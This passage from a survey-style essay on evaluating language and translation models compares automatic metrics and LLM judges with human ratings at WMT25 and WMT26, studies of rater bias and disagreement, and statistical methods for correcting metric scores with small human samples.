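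AutoRank did worst at identifying the best system. It placed Shy-hunyuan-MT first in every language pair except English to Bhojpuri, while people gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest average of any system in 13 of the 16, including one tie. AutoRank's top system also had the highest human average only in Korean and Bhojpuri. In Italian, the human ratings could not separate Shy-hunyuan-MT from the leaders. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a strong system, and people rated it among the top five in 13 of the 15 language pairs where AutoRank had placed it first. But readers of the August ranking would usually have been wrong to conclude that it was the best, which is the kind of claim developers most like to publish.

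### Human ratings for every system at WMT26

In 2025, the organisers reserved places in the human evaluation for the eight best constrained systems (open models with at most 20 billion parameters) and filled the rest by AutoRank. Systems that missed the cut kept their metric ranking as the official result. In Egyptian Arabic, Command A was the last unconstrained system to get in, with an August AutoRank of 8.3. The next system, at 8.4, received no human ratings. If Command A's metric scores had been slightly worse, people would not have rated it, and they placed it second. IRB-MT was only 22nd of the 37 entries on AutoRank, and people rated it because it was a constrained system. The metrics may have misjudged some of the 19 unrated entries just as badly.

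The organisers changed this procedure for 2026. In March, Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would evaluate all systems, with "no downsampling using automatic metrics". The rules (WMT26, 2026) allowed exceptions for obviously broken systems and, if the number of entries was extremely high, for the weakest unconstrained ones. To make this feasible, the organisers planned to use dynamic sampling, choosing what to rate next as results came in. They also decided not to publish a preliminary ranking based on metrics.

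They have since released the ratings. *In the Blind*, a paper by one of the participating teams, recalculated the results for 44 systems in 16 language pairs. Translations that people had written from scratch came first, whether the team averaged over passages or documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Lumen, a 14-billion-parameter model, were among the highest-rated machine systems.

Requiring human evaluation still leaves a role for metrics while human results are pending, as Lumen also shows. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) explains that it used an LLM judge because the official human results were not yet available. It used the judge to compare Lumen with larger models in 23 language pairs and to measure what each stage of the method added. The human ratings later supported the general impression that Lumen was strong.

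### How far newer metrics repair the problem

Defenders of metrics can reply that the early reversals involved BLEU and ROUGE, which count matching words, and that trained metrics and LLM judges have fixed this fault. WMT25 is a fair test of this claim because AutoRank included no overlap metric for 14 of the 16 language pairs.

The evidence on trained metrics is mostly unfavourable. *In the Blind* ran three of them without references and compared their scores with the WMT25 human ratings in seven language pairs. The average Kendall correlation with the human ranking of systems was 0.29 for MetricX, 0.17 for CometKiwi and 0.12 for xCOMET. AutoRank's correlation in the same language pairs was about 0.6, probably mostly because it also included LLM judges, ran MetricX and xCOMET with references, or both.

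For Egyptian Arabic, CometKiwi ranked people's two favourite systems, GPT-4.1 and Command A, 16th and 17th of 18. When GPT-4.1 acted as an LLM judge, with a prompt that named the target language, its top five systems were the same five that people rated highest. It agreed with people on 117 of the 150 pairs, or 78%, compared with 40% for AutoRank. The newer metric therefore corrected much of the failure, but averaging it with the other metrics hid the improvement. Even so, the judge badly underestimated the gap between GPT-4.1 and Shy-hunyuan-MT, scoring their translations 84.1 and 75.0 where people gave 77.0 and 3.2.

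Some developers have already moved from trained metrics to LLM judges. *North Small Translate*, whose first author is also Kocmi, states that xCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation, and uses GPT-5.6 Sol to judge adequacy and fluency separately. An LLM judge is also an automatic metric, so Kocmi still relies on one to report on his own team's model, although as an organiser he removed metrics from the selection of WMT entries.

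The contrast between old and new metrics is also less sharp than the reply suggests. For Bhojpuri, chrF++ matched human judgement on 84% of system pairs, a higher rate than the newer metrics reached in most languages, though the systems varied so widely in quality that many of the comparisons were easy. In the 2026 data, *In the Blind* ranked 30 systems with the related metric chrF and found a Kendall correlation of 0.82 with the human ranking when the references were human translations. The correlation was 0.83 with references that the team had selected from machine translations. But GPT-5.5 ranked first when scored against the machine references and eighth in the human ranking. It had written 23% of those references itself, so its score was higher because its translations resembled its own work.

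LLM judges can have trouble with unfamiliar kinds of translation too. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a judge that works without reference translations. It gave machine translations corrected by people an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, and translations written by people from scratch an average rank of 13.3. Before the human results came out, its developers offered two explanations. The judge might be right to rank polished text above first drafts, or it might penalise translators for departing from the structure of the original. The human ratings make the second more likely, since people ranked the from-scratch translations first, although the two rankings cover different sets of languages. Like BLEU in 2005, the judge underrated the entry least like ordinary machine translation.

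## The case that human ratings are also an unreliable standard

A disagreement between a metric and human raters counts against the metric only if the raters are right. Researchers sceptical of human ratings argue that raters often make mistakes, and that anyone who treats the average rating as the truth will blame some of those mistakes on the metric.

Let $q_{ij}$ be the quality of model *i*'s output on input *j*, as a careful and well-informed reader would judge it. The rating that a study actually collects is

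$$h_{ij}=q_{ij}+c_i+u_{ij},$$

where $c_i$ is the raters' average error for model *i* and $u_{ij}$ is random error, which averages zero. As with a metric, only the random error shrinks as the sample grows, so if raters overrate one model more than another, even a huge human study can put the wrong model ahead. On some questions, careful readers disagree among themselves, and then there is no single $q_{ij}$ for the ratings to approach.

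### Random disagreement

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 untrained people to read five texts each, which were stories, news articles or recipes, and say whether a person or a program had written each one. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the readers were right 57.9% of the time when the program was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was its successor, GPT-3.

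With GPT-3, readers barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of Cohen's kappa that works for any number of raters, was between 0 and 0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Yet the readers called about half of their answers definite. In a sample of 150 explanations, comments about form, such as spelling and style, were nearly twice as common as comments about content, and readers cited the same features as evidence for opposite answers. Clark and colleagues then gave 1,170 new readers one of three short training exercises. The most effective exercise, three practice texts with explained answers, raised accuracy to only 55%.

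Guessing who wrote a text is a different task from rating its quality, and two texts that readers can't tell apart may be equally good. The study still gives reason to be cautious about quick ratings from untrained people, because its participants mostly looked at features that GPT-3 already handled well.

Agreement can also look poor among well-trained raters if their scores hardly vary. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 predict how the European Court of Human Rights would decide freedom-of-expression cases and explain its reasoning. They gave the model either no guidance on method, an expert's step-by-step method or the court's own guide. Three senior law students and three LLM judges then scored, from 1 to 5, how comprehensively the model covered each of four legal steps. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.09 among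 the students and 0.41 among the judges. Each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (Spearman 0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges shared a pattern of their own and were not a valid substitute for people.

The alpha of 0.09 understates how well the students agreed. Their scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but most scores were 4 or 5, and agreement on very common scores does little to raise alpha or kappa. All three students also ranked the three prompts in the same order, and so did all three judges.

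The low alpha also limits how well any judge could have done. If single raters have reliability α, the average of *k* raters can correlate with a perfect judge's scores at no more than about

$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{k\alpha}{1+(k-1)\alpha}}.$$

With three raters and an alpha of 0.09, this maximum is 0.48. The figure is rough because alpha is not exactly the reliability the formula requires, but the best judge's correlation of 0.33 is stronger relative to 0.48 than to 1. The weak correlations on single items are therefore poor evidence that the judges measured the wrong thing.

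### Crowd workers and professional translators

A bias that raters share is harder to notice than random error, because the raters agree with each other. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, looked for such bias by having professional translators re-rate leading entries from WMT's 2020 competition. Three translators marked the errors in each passage under MQM, with the whole document in view. A separate group of professionals and a group of crowd workers scored the same translations from 0 to 6. In WMT's original Chinese-to-English evaluation, crowd workers had scored each output from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a reference translation. The table shows where each group ranked four of the Chinese-to-English translations.

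| Translation | Original crowd ratings (of 9) | Crowd, 0–6 scale (of 10) | Professionals, 0–6 scale (of 10) | Professionals, MQM (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| DiDi NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The two groups of professionals produced almost identical rankings despite using different methods. The two crowdsourced groups disagreed with each other and with the professionals. Nine translations have both original ratings and MQM scores, and the two rankings put 18 of the 36 possible pairs in the same order, the number expected from guessing.

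For English to German, where the original raters were researchers and translators, they and the professionals ranked 29 of the 45 pairs of translations in the same order. They disagreed most about a human translation whose writers had reworded an existing one as freely as they could. The original raters put it last of ten, while the professionals put it third, behind the other two human translations. Freitag and colleagues say this supports the idea that less expert raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

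Metrics predicted the professionals' ranking of the machine systems better than the original human ratings did. The metrics' average Kendall correlation with MQM was 0.64 for English to German and 0.44 for Chinese to English, compared with 0.33 and 0.29 for the original ratings. This is the best evidence for the sceptical view, because a researcher who had trusted a typical metric over WMT's own raters would have been right more often.

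### Confidence, length and reputation

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They told five language models to answer normally, assertively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowd workers, who didn't see these instructions, marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves.

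| Style of answer | Answers with factual errors, according to the crowd | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowd found fewer errors in the assertive answers than in the cautious ones, while the researchers found the opposite. In a comparison between an assertive model and a cautious one, the crowd's misjudgement would shift the gap by about 17 percentage points in favour of the assertive model. The researchers were not neutral, since they knew what they were testing, and the cautious answers contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter. But those facts can hardly explain why the crowd found so few errors in the assertive answers.

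In an earlier experiment in the same study, raters preferred longer answers, up to the length at which repetition became a problem. Factual errors lowered overall scores much less than refusals did. Raters also let one fault affect their view of another. When the researchers paired a question with the answer to a different one, crowd workers marked that answer as less factual, although its facts had not changed. Such errors matter more if developers train on the ratings, because training can then make wrong answers more convincing.

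Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found a similar problem when they trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. In a blind test on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On Natural Questions, a test of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before this training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. The models had learned ChatGPT's style, including its lists and authoritative tone, but not its knowledge.

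The raters were partly right, because the imitation models followed instructions far better than the originals. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect that conversational training hurt performance on tests in other formats. But the ratings could not support the claims of near parity with ChatGPT that developers of similar models were making at the time.

A model's reputation can influence ratings too. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people complete three tasks with one of six GPT or Claude models. Each participant first read a page that described the model accurately, or as better or worse than it was. Before using the model, people who had read an inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who had read an unflattering one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed after people used the model but did not close, even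 though those who had read inflated descriptions were given weaker models on average. The description had no detectable effect on the quality of what people produced with the model.

Morabito and colleagues also found that people's opinions changed according to whether the model had met their expectations, while the quality of the finished work did not predict the change. The second result is less secure because quality was measured by a GPT-5 judge whose scores correlated at only 0.30 with human ratings, about the same as human raters' scores did with each other. Such a noisy measure could hide a moderate relationship. The study is also not direct evidence against rankings like Chatbot Arena's, where voters don't see the models' names until they have voted, although some may recognise a model by its style.

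### Questions with no single right rating

Even careful, unbiased raters would sometimes disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed human ratings of three kinds of software text, including commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to changes in code. Six people had rated how well each of 400 commit messages explained the reason for the change, on a scale from 0 to 4. Their ratings differed by two points or more on half of the messages.

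He and colleagues argue that a single correct rating may not exist for subjective qualities like this one. A newcomer to a project may need an explanation that an experienced colleague finds tedious. If three people rate a text 1, 3 and 5, the median of 3 matches only one person's rating, yet a judge that answers 3 is scored as fully correct. We can't tell from one set of ratings whether such a spread comes from carelessness or from real differences between readers. Asking the same people again would help, since careless ratings would change and settled opinions would mostly stay the same.

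He and colleagues propose a score for ranking LLM judges that gives more weight to texts on which people agree more closely than random ratings would. A text rated 1, 3 and 5 gets no weight. This keeps noise out of the ranking, but a judge can score well with little testing on disputed texts, which He and colleagues would leave to human reviewers.

### The matched human baseline

Human disagreement also makes it easy to overrate an LLM judge. Studies often measure how well the judge agrees with a panel's pooled rating, then compare that with how well individual people agree with each other. This favours the judge, because pooling evens out individual quirks and gives it a steadier target. Suppose five people rate a text 1, 3, 3, 3 and 5, and a judge gives it 4. The judge is 1 point from the panel's mean of 3, while pairs of people differ by 1.6 points on average. The matched baseline from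 He and colleagues compares people with a pooled rating too.

1. The median of the five ratings is 3, so the judge is 1 point away from the pooled rating.
2. Two people are 1.6 points apart on average, across the ten possible pairs. By the usual comparison, the judge looks better than a person.
3. Now hold out one person at a time and take the median of the other four, which is 3 in every case. The held-out people are 2, 0, 0, 0 and 2 points away from it, or 0.8 on average.
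4. The judge's 1 point is worse than this 0.8, so its apparent advantage has gone.

The real calculation applies Krippendorff's alpha to the same pairs of scores, for all texts and raters, instead of measuring distances. The table shows some of the results for the judges that performed best in the original studies.

| Texts | Judge | Judge and pooled rating | Between people | Held-out person and the rest |
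|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of code, all texts | Mistral Large | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Reasons in commit messages, all texts | GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Reasons in commit messages, most disputed half | GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Content of Python code summaries, most disputed 12% | GPT-4-turbo | 0.41 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

On the full sets of texts, the judge goes from being ahead of people to being behind them, although the gap on readability is not statistically significant. On the disputed commit messages, most of GPT-4's lead disappears, and the rest could be due to chance.

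Matching makes no difference to the last row. With only three raters, a held-out person is compared with a panel of two, so pooling removes little noise. The choice of texts matters more, because these summaries are in the disputed group only if the three raters gave three different scores, which guarantees low agreement among them. A scorer who had no part in the selection isn't affected in this way. To measure the effect, He and colleagues treated one person as the judge and selected summaries using only the other two raters' disagreement. The person then beat the matched baseline by 0.39 for Python and 0.48 for Java. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.30 and 0.26.

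Newer judges did not consistently do better. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.17 and 0.19 on readability, well below the held-out person's 0.40. The main exception was CodeVisionary, a method in which several LLM agents score a text separately and then negotiate. It scored 0.52 on readability, and its lead was statistically significant when it and the held-out person were compared with the same panel. But on the reasons in commit messages, it scored 0.37 against the held-out person's 0.78. An LLM judge can therefore match people on some tasks, but a higher agreement figure alone does not show that it does. Even when the comparison is fair, a higher score shows only that the judge is closer to the consensus, which may be wrong.

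### Whether unreliable ratings justify trusting a metric

Most metrics are trusted because they agree with human ratings, so if those ratings are unreliable, the case for the metrics is also weaker, unless the raters' errors were random.

Random error in human ratings lowers their measured agreement with a metric, so the metric may be better than its validation results suggest. A metric trained on many noisy ratings can also average out much of the noise. This may partly explain why, in Freitag and colleagues' study, metrics agreed with the professionals more closely than the original raters did.

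A bias shared by raters and a metric raises their agreement. When Gudibande and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge, its scores followed the same trends as the crowd's. In a validation study, this agreement would have counted in GPT-4's favour, although neither set of ratings showed that the models' factual knowledge had not improved. In Freitag and colleagues' study, the metrics and the Chinese-to-English crowd both underrated human translations. When the ranking included these translations, the metrics' average correlation with the professionals' ratings fell from 0.64 to 0.12 for English to German, and from 0.44 to 0.16 for Chinese to English.

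Freitag and colleagues discovered the crowd's errors only by consulting better human raters, because a disagreement between crowd and metric could not have shown which was wrong. Anyone who dismisses human ratings in favour of a metric therefore needs separate evidence that the raters erred. For the Egyptian Arabic reversals at WMT25, the evidence suggests the raters were right. They agreed closely, and the output was probably in the wrong variety of Arabic, which would explain their low scores. Close agreement alone would not have been enough to support the ratings, since Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers had also agreed fairly well about factual errors, at 0.64 on a chance-corrected scale.

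### Better standards for particular claims

Verified answers are the best standard for claims about correctness, because a confident tone doesn't affect whether a model's answer matches them. But they exist only for questions with checkable answers, and they don't measure whether an explanation is clear or useful.

Expert error marking suits longer texts with faults that a rater can point to, such as mistranslations. Raters must justify a low score, which discourages them from penalising a translation merely because it isn't literal. They still disagree, however. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites agreement between pairs of Freitag and colleagues' translators of about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, which it describes as significantly better than agreement under simpler rating methods. The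 strictest Chinese-to-English translator also deducted nearly twice as many points per passage as the most lenient. This did little harm to the ranking, because each translator rated all ten versions of the same documents.

The main drawback is cost. Freitag and colleagues estimated that reproducing their full ranking with a Kendall correlation of 0.9 would take 951 passage ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. Rating three consecutive sentences from each of many documents gave more accurate results than rating longer stretches of fewer documents. Since the professionals' plain 0–6 scores led to nearly the same ranking as error marking, a team that can't afford both professional raters and error marking should probably pay for the professionals first. Error marking becomes more useful when systems are close in quality.

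If the claim is that users prefer one model to another, the users' choices are the right standard, and an expert who disagrees is answering a different question. The raters should come from the group the claim is about and shouldn't know which model wrote which text. When raters disagree, the share who prefer each model is more informative than an average score.

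## The case for correcting metric scores with a small human sample

Researchers who favour correction score every output with a metric, have people rate a small random sample, and use that sample to estimate how far the metric's average is from the human average. They do this separately for each model, so they don't have to assume that the metric's error is the same for all of them. The method still depends on human ratings being a sound standard, so it doesn't answer the objections in the previous section.

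### Checking, replacing and correcting

Most studies use the human subset, the outputs that people also rate, to check the metric. Researchers calculate a correlation or a kappa, as Hossain and colleagues did with their 300 completions, and if agreement looks high, they report the metric's scores unchanged. If the metric overrates one model by five points, that error stays in the result.

Another option is to report the average human rating in the subset and discard the metric scores. This is simple and unbiased, and it needs no judge, but it wastes any useful information in the metric scores.

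Correction uses the human-rated subset to estimate the metric's average error, then subtracts that estimate from the metric's score. This widens the margin of error, because an estimate from a small sample is uncertain. The human ratings alone already give an unbiased estimate, so correction is worth the extra work only if it gives a more precise answer from the same ratings.

### How the correction works

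Suppose a model has produced *N* outputs and the metric has scored all of them. People rate *n* of these, chosen at random. Write *S* for this subset, and $m_j$ and $h_j$ for the metric score and human rating of output *j*. The corrected estimate of the model's average human rating is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}m_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in S}(h_j-m_j).$$

The first term is the metric's average score over all outputs. The second is the average human score minus the average metric score on the subset that people rated.

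Every output has the same chance of being in the subset. Over all the subsets that chance could have produced, the second term therefore averages $\bar h-\bar m$, the difference between the human and metric averages for all *N* outputs. The expected value of the whole estimate is

$$\bar m+(\bar h-\bar m)=\bar h.$$

The corrected estimate is unbiased whether the scores come from BLEU, an LLM judge or a random number generator, because the metric cancels out. A bad metric only makes the estimate less precise.

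The table gives an invented example with 1,000 outputs per model, of which people rated 50.

| Model | Metric average, all 1,000 | Metric average, rated 50 | Human average, rated 50 | Correction | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 77 | 66 | −11 | 67 |
| B | 74 | 74 | 70 | −4 | 70 |

A's average metric score is 4 points higher than B's. But the metric overrates A by about 11 points and B by about 4, a difference of 7, so after correction B's average is about 3 points higher than A's.

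Model A's corrected average is one point above its human average. The 50 rated outputs scored a point lower on the metric than A's outputs in general, so people had probably drawn a slightly weak sample. Rearranging the formula makes this adjustment explicit, and also allows a weight λ on it:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar h_S+\lambda\,(\bar m-\bar m_S),$$

where the subscript marks an average over the subset. With λ = 1 this is the formula above, and with λ = 0 it is the plain human average. The bracket averages zero over all possible subsets, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance.

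The weight λ matters because a poor metric's scores are little guide to whether the sample was weak or strong, so adjusting for them mostly adds noise. The variance is lowest at $\lambda=\rho\,\sigma_h/\sigma_m$, where ρ is the correlation between metric scores and human ratings, and $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_m$ are the standard deviations of the human ratings and metric scores. If the standard deviations are equal, ρ is 0.3 and the metric has scored a very large number of outputs, the full correction (λ = 1) has 40% more variance than the human average alone. Using λ = 0.3 instead gives 9% less variance than the human average.

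Correcting metric scores with a small human sample is an older idea than LLM judges. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) applied control variates, a technique from simulation research, to metrics like ROUGE. Angelopoulos and co-workers (2023) published a general version in *Science* as prediction-powered inference (PPI), which also covers quantities such as medians and regression coefficients. The 2018 estimator already included a weight, and Angelopoulos and co-workers later added one to PPI in a refinement called PPI++.

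In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) found a case where the weight was essential. They evaluated models that predict the effects of protein mutations, using another model's predictions in place of most laboratory measurements. Unweighted PPI did worse than the laboratory measurements alone, while PPI++ was as precise as about 50% more laboratory measurements would have been.

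In practice, researchers estimate the best λ from the same small subset, which reintroduces a little bias. Chaganty and colleagues proved that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, while the random error shrinks only as 1/√*n*, so the bias soon becomes negligible by comparison.

### Two demonstrations

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a free software package that applies the correction to common significance tests, and demonstrates it on two datasets.

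The first dataset is synthetic. In its scenario, a student is building a program for practising job interviews and adds style rules to make the written feedback plainer and shorter. An LLM judge gives the feedback on each of 60 practice sessions a score out of 25, with and without the rules. The simulation gives the new feedback a true advantage of 1.5 points, but also makes the judge reward length, which almost cancels that advantage. On the judge's scores, the new feedback is 0.08 points worse, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.15 to 0.98. The student would conclude that the rules had made no difference.

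The student then rates both versions of 15 sessions without knowing which is which. Agreement with the judge looks high, at 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the corrected result is a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. Nobody had to suspect that length was the problem, because the correction depends only on the size of the judge's error, not its cause.

Fifteen ratings per version are not always enough. Over 60 random draws, the gain averaged 1.46 points with the correction and 0.24 without it, but the correction changed the student's conclusion in only about 63% of draws.

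The second dataset consists of 860 real essays on four topics by US students learning English. Trained raters had scored every essay from 1 to 5, and their averages for the four topics were nearly equal, between 3.06 and 3.15. Six LLM judges from different model families also scored the essays, and Arawjo averaged their scores. The table shows the p-value for a difference between topics, which is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the topics were equal.

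| Scores used | p-value |
|---|---|
| Judges' scores, uncorrected | 0.00019 |
| Judges' scores, corrected with 30 human ratings per topic | 0.31 |
| Human ratings of all 860 essays | 0.47 |

A researcher who relied on the judges would have reported a highly significant difference that did not exist, because the judges overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06. The usual check, measuring agreement between judges and raters, would not have revealed the mistake, since their weighted kappa was 0.66, which is conventionally considered substantial agreement.

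Arawjo repeated the analysis 300 times, each with a new random choice of the 30 essays per topic. The corrected analysis produced a false finding in 3.7% of these runs, as did an analysis of the 30 human ratings per topic alone, so replacing the judges with those ratings would have been just as safe. Correction's potential advantage is in detecting real differences, but this dataset had almost none. In separate simulations with three groups, correction raised the chance of detecting a real difference by about 9 percentage points on average, compared with using the human subset alone.

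### How many human ratings a metric saves

The effective sample size is the number of human ratings that would alone give the precision reached by the human ratings and metric scores together. With the best weight, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1-\rho^2\,(1-n/N)}.$$

For 30 human ratings, 300 outputs and ρ² = 0.4, this gives 30/(1 − 0.4 × 0.9), or about 47, so using the metric is equivalent to adding 17 human ratings. The next table shows how the result for 30 human ratings changes with the metric's quality and the number of outputs it scores.

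| ρ² | 300 outputs | 3,000 outputs | Unlimited outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 0.2 | 37 | 37 | 38 |
| 0.4 | 47 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 65 | 74 | 75 |
| 0.8 | 107 | 144 | 150 |

Scoring more outputs with the metric soon stops helping, because the human sample limits how precisely we can estimate the metric's error. Using a better metric helps much more. Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and abandoning the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. The median kappa of 0.22 in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* suggests that many judges would fail this test.

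If two models respond to the same inputs, a claim of improvement is about the difference between their scores on each input, so ρ should be the correlation between the differences in metric scores and the differences in human scores. This can be much lower than the correlation between metric and human scores over all outputs.

The table shows the practical effect of the saving in the earlier example, where model A was better than model B by 0.1 standard deviations. It gives the chance of picking A with 10,000 metric scores per model, 100 human ratings per model, or both.

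| Evidence | Metric biased by 0.06 against A | Metric biased by 0.12 against A |
|---|---|---|
| Metric alone | 99.8% | 8% |
| People alone | 76% | 76% |
| Both, ρ² = 0.4 | 82% | 82% |
| Both, ρ² = 0.8 | 94% | 94% |

Correction is less accurate here than a metric with a small bias, but its result doesn't depend on the bias. To reach 95% accuracy, a team would need about 540 human ratings per model if it used ratings alone, and about 330 if it used them to correct a metric whose ρ² is 0.4. Correction therefore reduces the number of ratings needed for close comparisons, but 30 ratings are still too few.

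### Noise in the human ratings

People's disagreements limit the saving as well. In the version of the formula from Chaganty and colleagues, *r* is the correlation between the metric and the average rating that an unlimited number of people would give each output. The normalised noise, γ, is the variance among different people's ratings of the same output, divided by the variance of those ideal averages between outputs. If the metric has scored many more outputs than people have rated, the number of human ratings needed falls by a factor of

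$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-r^2+\gamma}.$$

This is the same result as before, because noise in single ratings lowers their squared correlation with the metric from $r^2$ to $r^2/(1+\gamma)$. The longer formula has the advantage of separating error in the metric from noise in the ratings. When crowd workers rated the overall quality of news summaries, $\gamma$ was 1.00, so even a perfect metric, with $r = 1$, could only have halved the number of ratings needed.

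Chaganty and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 human judgements of news summaries and of answers to questions, using ROUGE, other overlap metrics and a measure of embedding similarity. The method reduced the number of human ratings needed by only 7% to 13%. Without noise in the ratings, the same metrics would have reduced that number by 30% to 41%.

One remedy was to have workers correct each summary and to measure how much they changed. This lowered γ to 0.36, so the team would have needed about a third fewer judgements for the same precision relative to the real spread in quality. But each correction cost about $0.40, 2.7 times the $0.15 price of a rating, so the noisier ratings were still cheaper overall. Corrections also measure something different from ratings, because a poor summary may be easy to fix.

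LLM judges correlate better with people than overlap metrics do, and they reduce the need for human labels more. Boyeau and colleagues applied PPI++ to 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 20 language models, revealing at most a few hundred votes at a time and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The effective sample size was 20% to 25% larger than the number of votes used, and up to 35% larger with other judges. The rankings also came closer to the ranking based on all the votes.

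### The limit of two

The gains are small partly because there is a mathematical limit on them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that when outputs are either right or wrong and the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

1. Replace each of the judge's verdicts with *p*, the probability that an output with that verdict is right. If 90% of the outputs that the judge accepts are right, every accepted output gets *p* = 0.9. This step cannot lower the squared correlation with the truth.
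2. An output with probability *p* is right with probability *p*, giving a squared error of (1 − *p*)², and wrong with probability 1 − *p*, giving a squared error of *p*². The average squared error is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*).
3. The variance of the true labels is *b*(1 − *b*). The squared correlation is the share of this variance that *p* explains, so ρ² = 1 − E[*p*(1 − *p*)]/(*b*(1 − *b*)), where E marks an average over outputs.
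4. Define the judge's error rate as the average probability that *p* assigns to the wrong label. This is E[2*p*(1 − *p*)], twice the squared error from step 2.
5. The model's own error rate is 1 − *b*. If the judge's is at least as high, E[*p*(1 − *p*)] is at least (1 − *b*)/2, and therefore ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/(2*b*).

The saving, 1/(1 − ρ²), is at most 2*b*. As *b* is at most 1, ρ² is at most one half and the saving is at most 2. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the limit is 1.6. Dorner and colleagues also show that the result holds if "no more accurate" means only that the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time but no more often than the model's outputs are. They prove that the weighted correction has the lowest variance of any unbiased method when both the labels and the verdicts are right-or-wrong, so no other unbiased method could exceed the limit in that case.

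The limit matters most for the newest models, because developers may have no judge better than the model they are evaluating. It rises when judging is easier than answering, for example from 2 to 4 if the judge makes half as many errors as the model. A reference solution can make judging easier, as it did when Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 its own worked answers to mathematics questions.

The theorem usually doesn't apply to a head-to-head comparison of two similar models. Each model wins about half the time, so *b* is about 0.5, and any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. The saving is still modest. If the judge's errors favour neither side, ρ is 1 less than twice the agreement rate. At 65% agreement, ρ² is 0.09 and the saving factor is only 1.10; at 85%, they are 0.49 and 1.96.

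Dorner and colleagues' experiments fit these calculations. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the best possible saving factor came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, judges giving plain verdicts produced a factor above 2 only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The factor also exceeded 2 in some other cases when the judge gave probabilities instead.

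### Correcting for a judge's error rates

Epidemiologists have long had another way to correct right-or-wrong verdicts, which they use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let *s* be the share of right answers that the judge accepts, *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and *a* the share of all answers that it accepts. The model's true accuracy is then

$$\theta=\frac{a-f}{s-f}.$$

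The earlier judge accepted 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so the formula corrects a score of 69% to (0.69 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 70%, which is the model's true accuracy.

The weakness of this misclassification correction is that it divides by *s* − *f*, which is small when the judge is poor. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with PPI on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models. When the other model was Qwen3-235B, the judge, GPT-5.2, chose Claude in 64% of the cases where people had chosen it and in 50% of the cases where they had not. *s* − *f* was therefore 0.14, and dividing by it magnifies every error in the numerator about seven times.

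For each pair of models, Chen and colleagues used 10% of the 414 to 494 votes as the human subset, and repeated the analysis with 1,000 random subsets. They used two judges, for six combinations of judge and model pair. The table shows the average width of the 90% confidence interval for Claude's win rate, where a width of 1 would cover every possible value.

| Method | Average width of the interval |
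|---|---|
| Misclassification correction | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| PPI without a weight | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| PPI++ | 0.27 to 0.30 |

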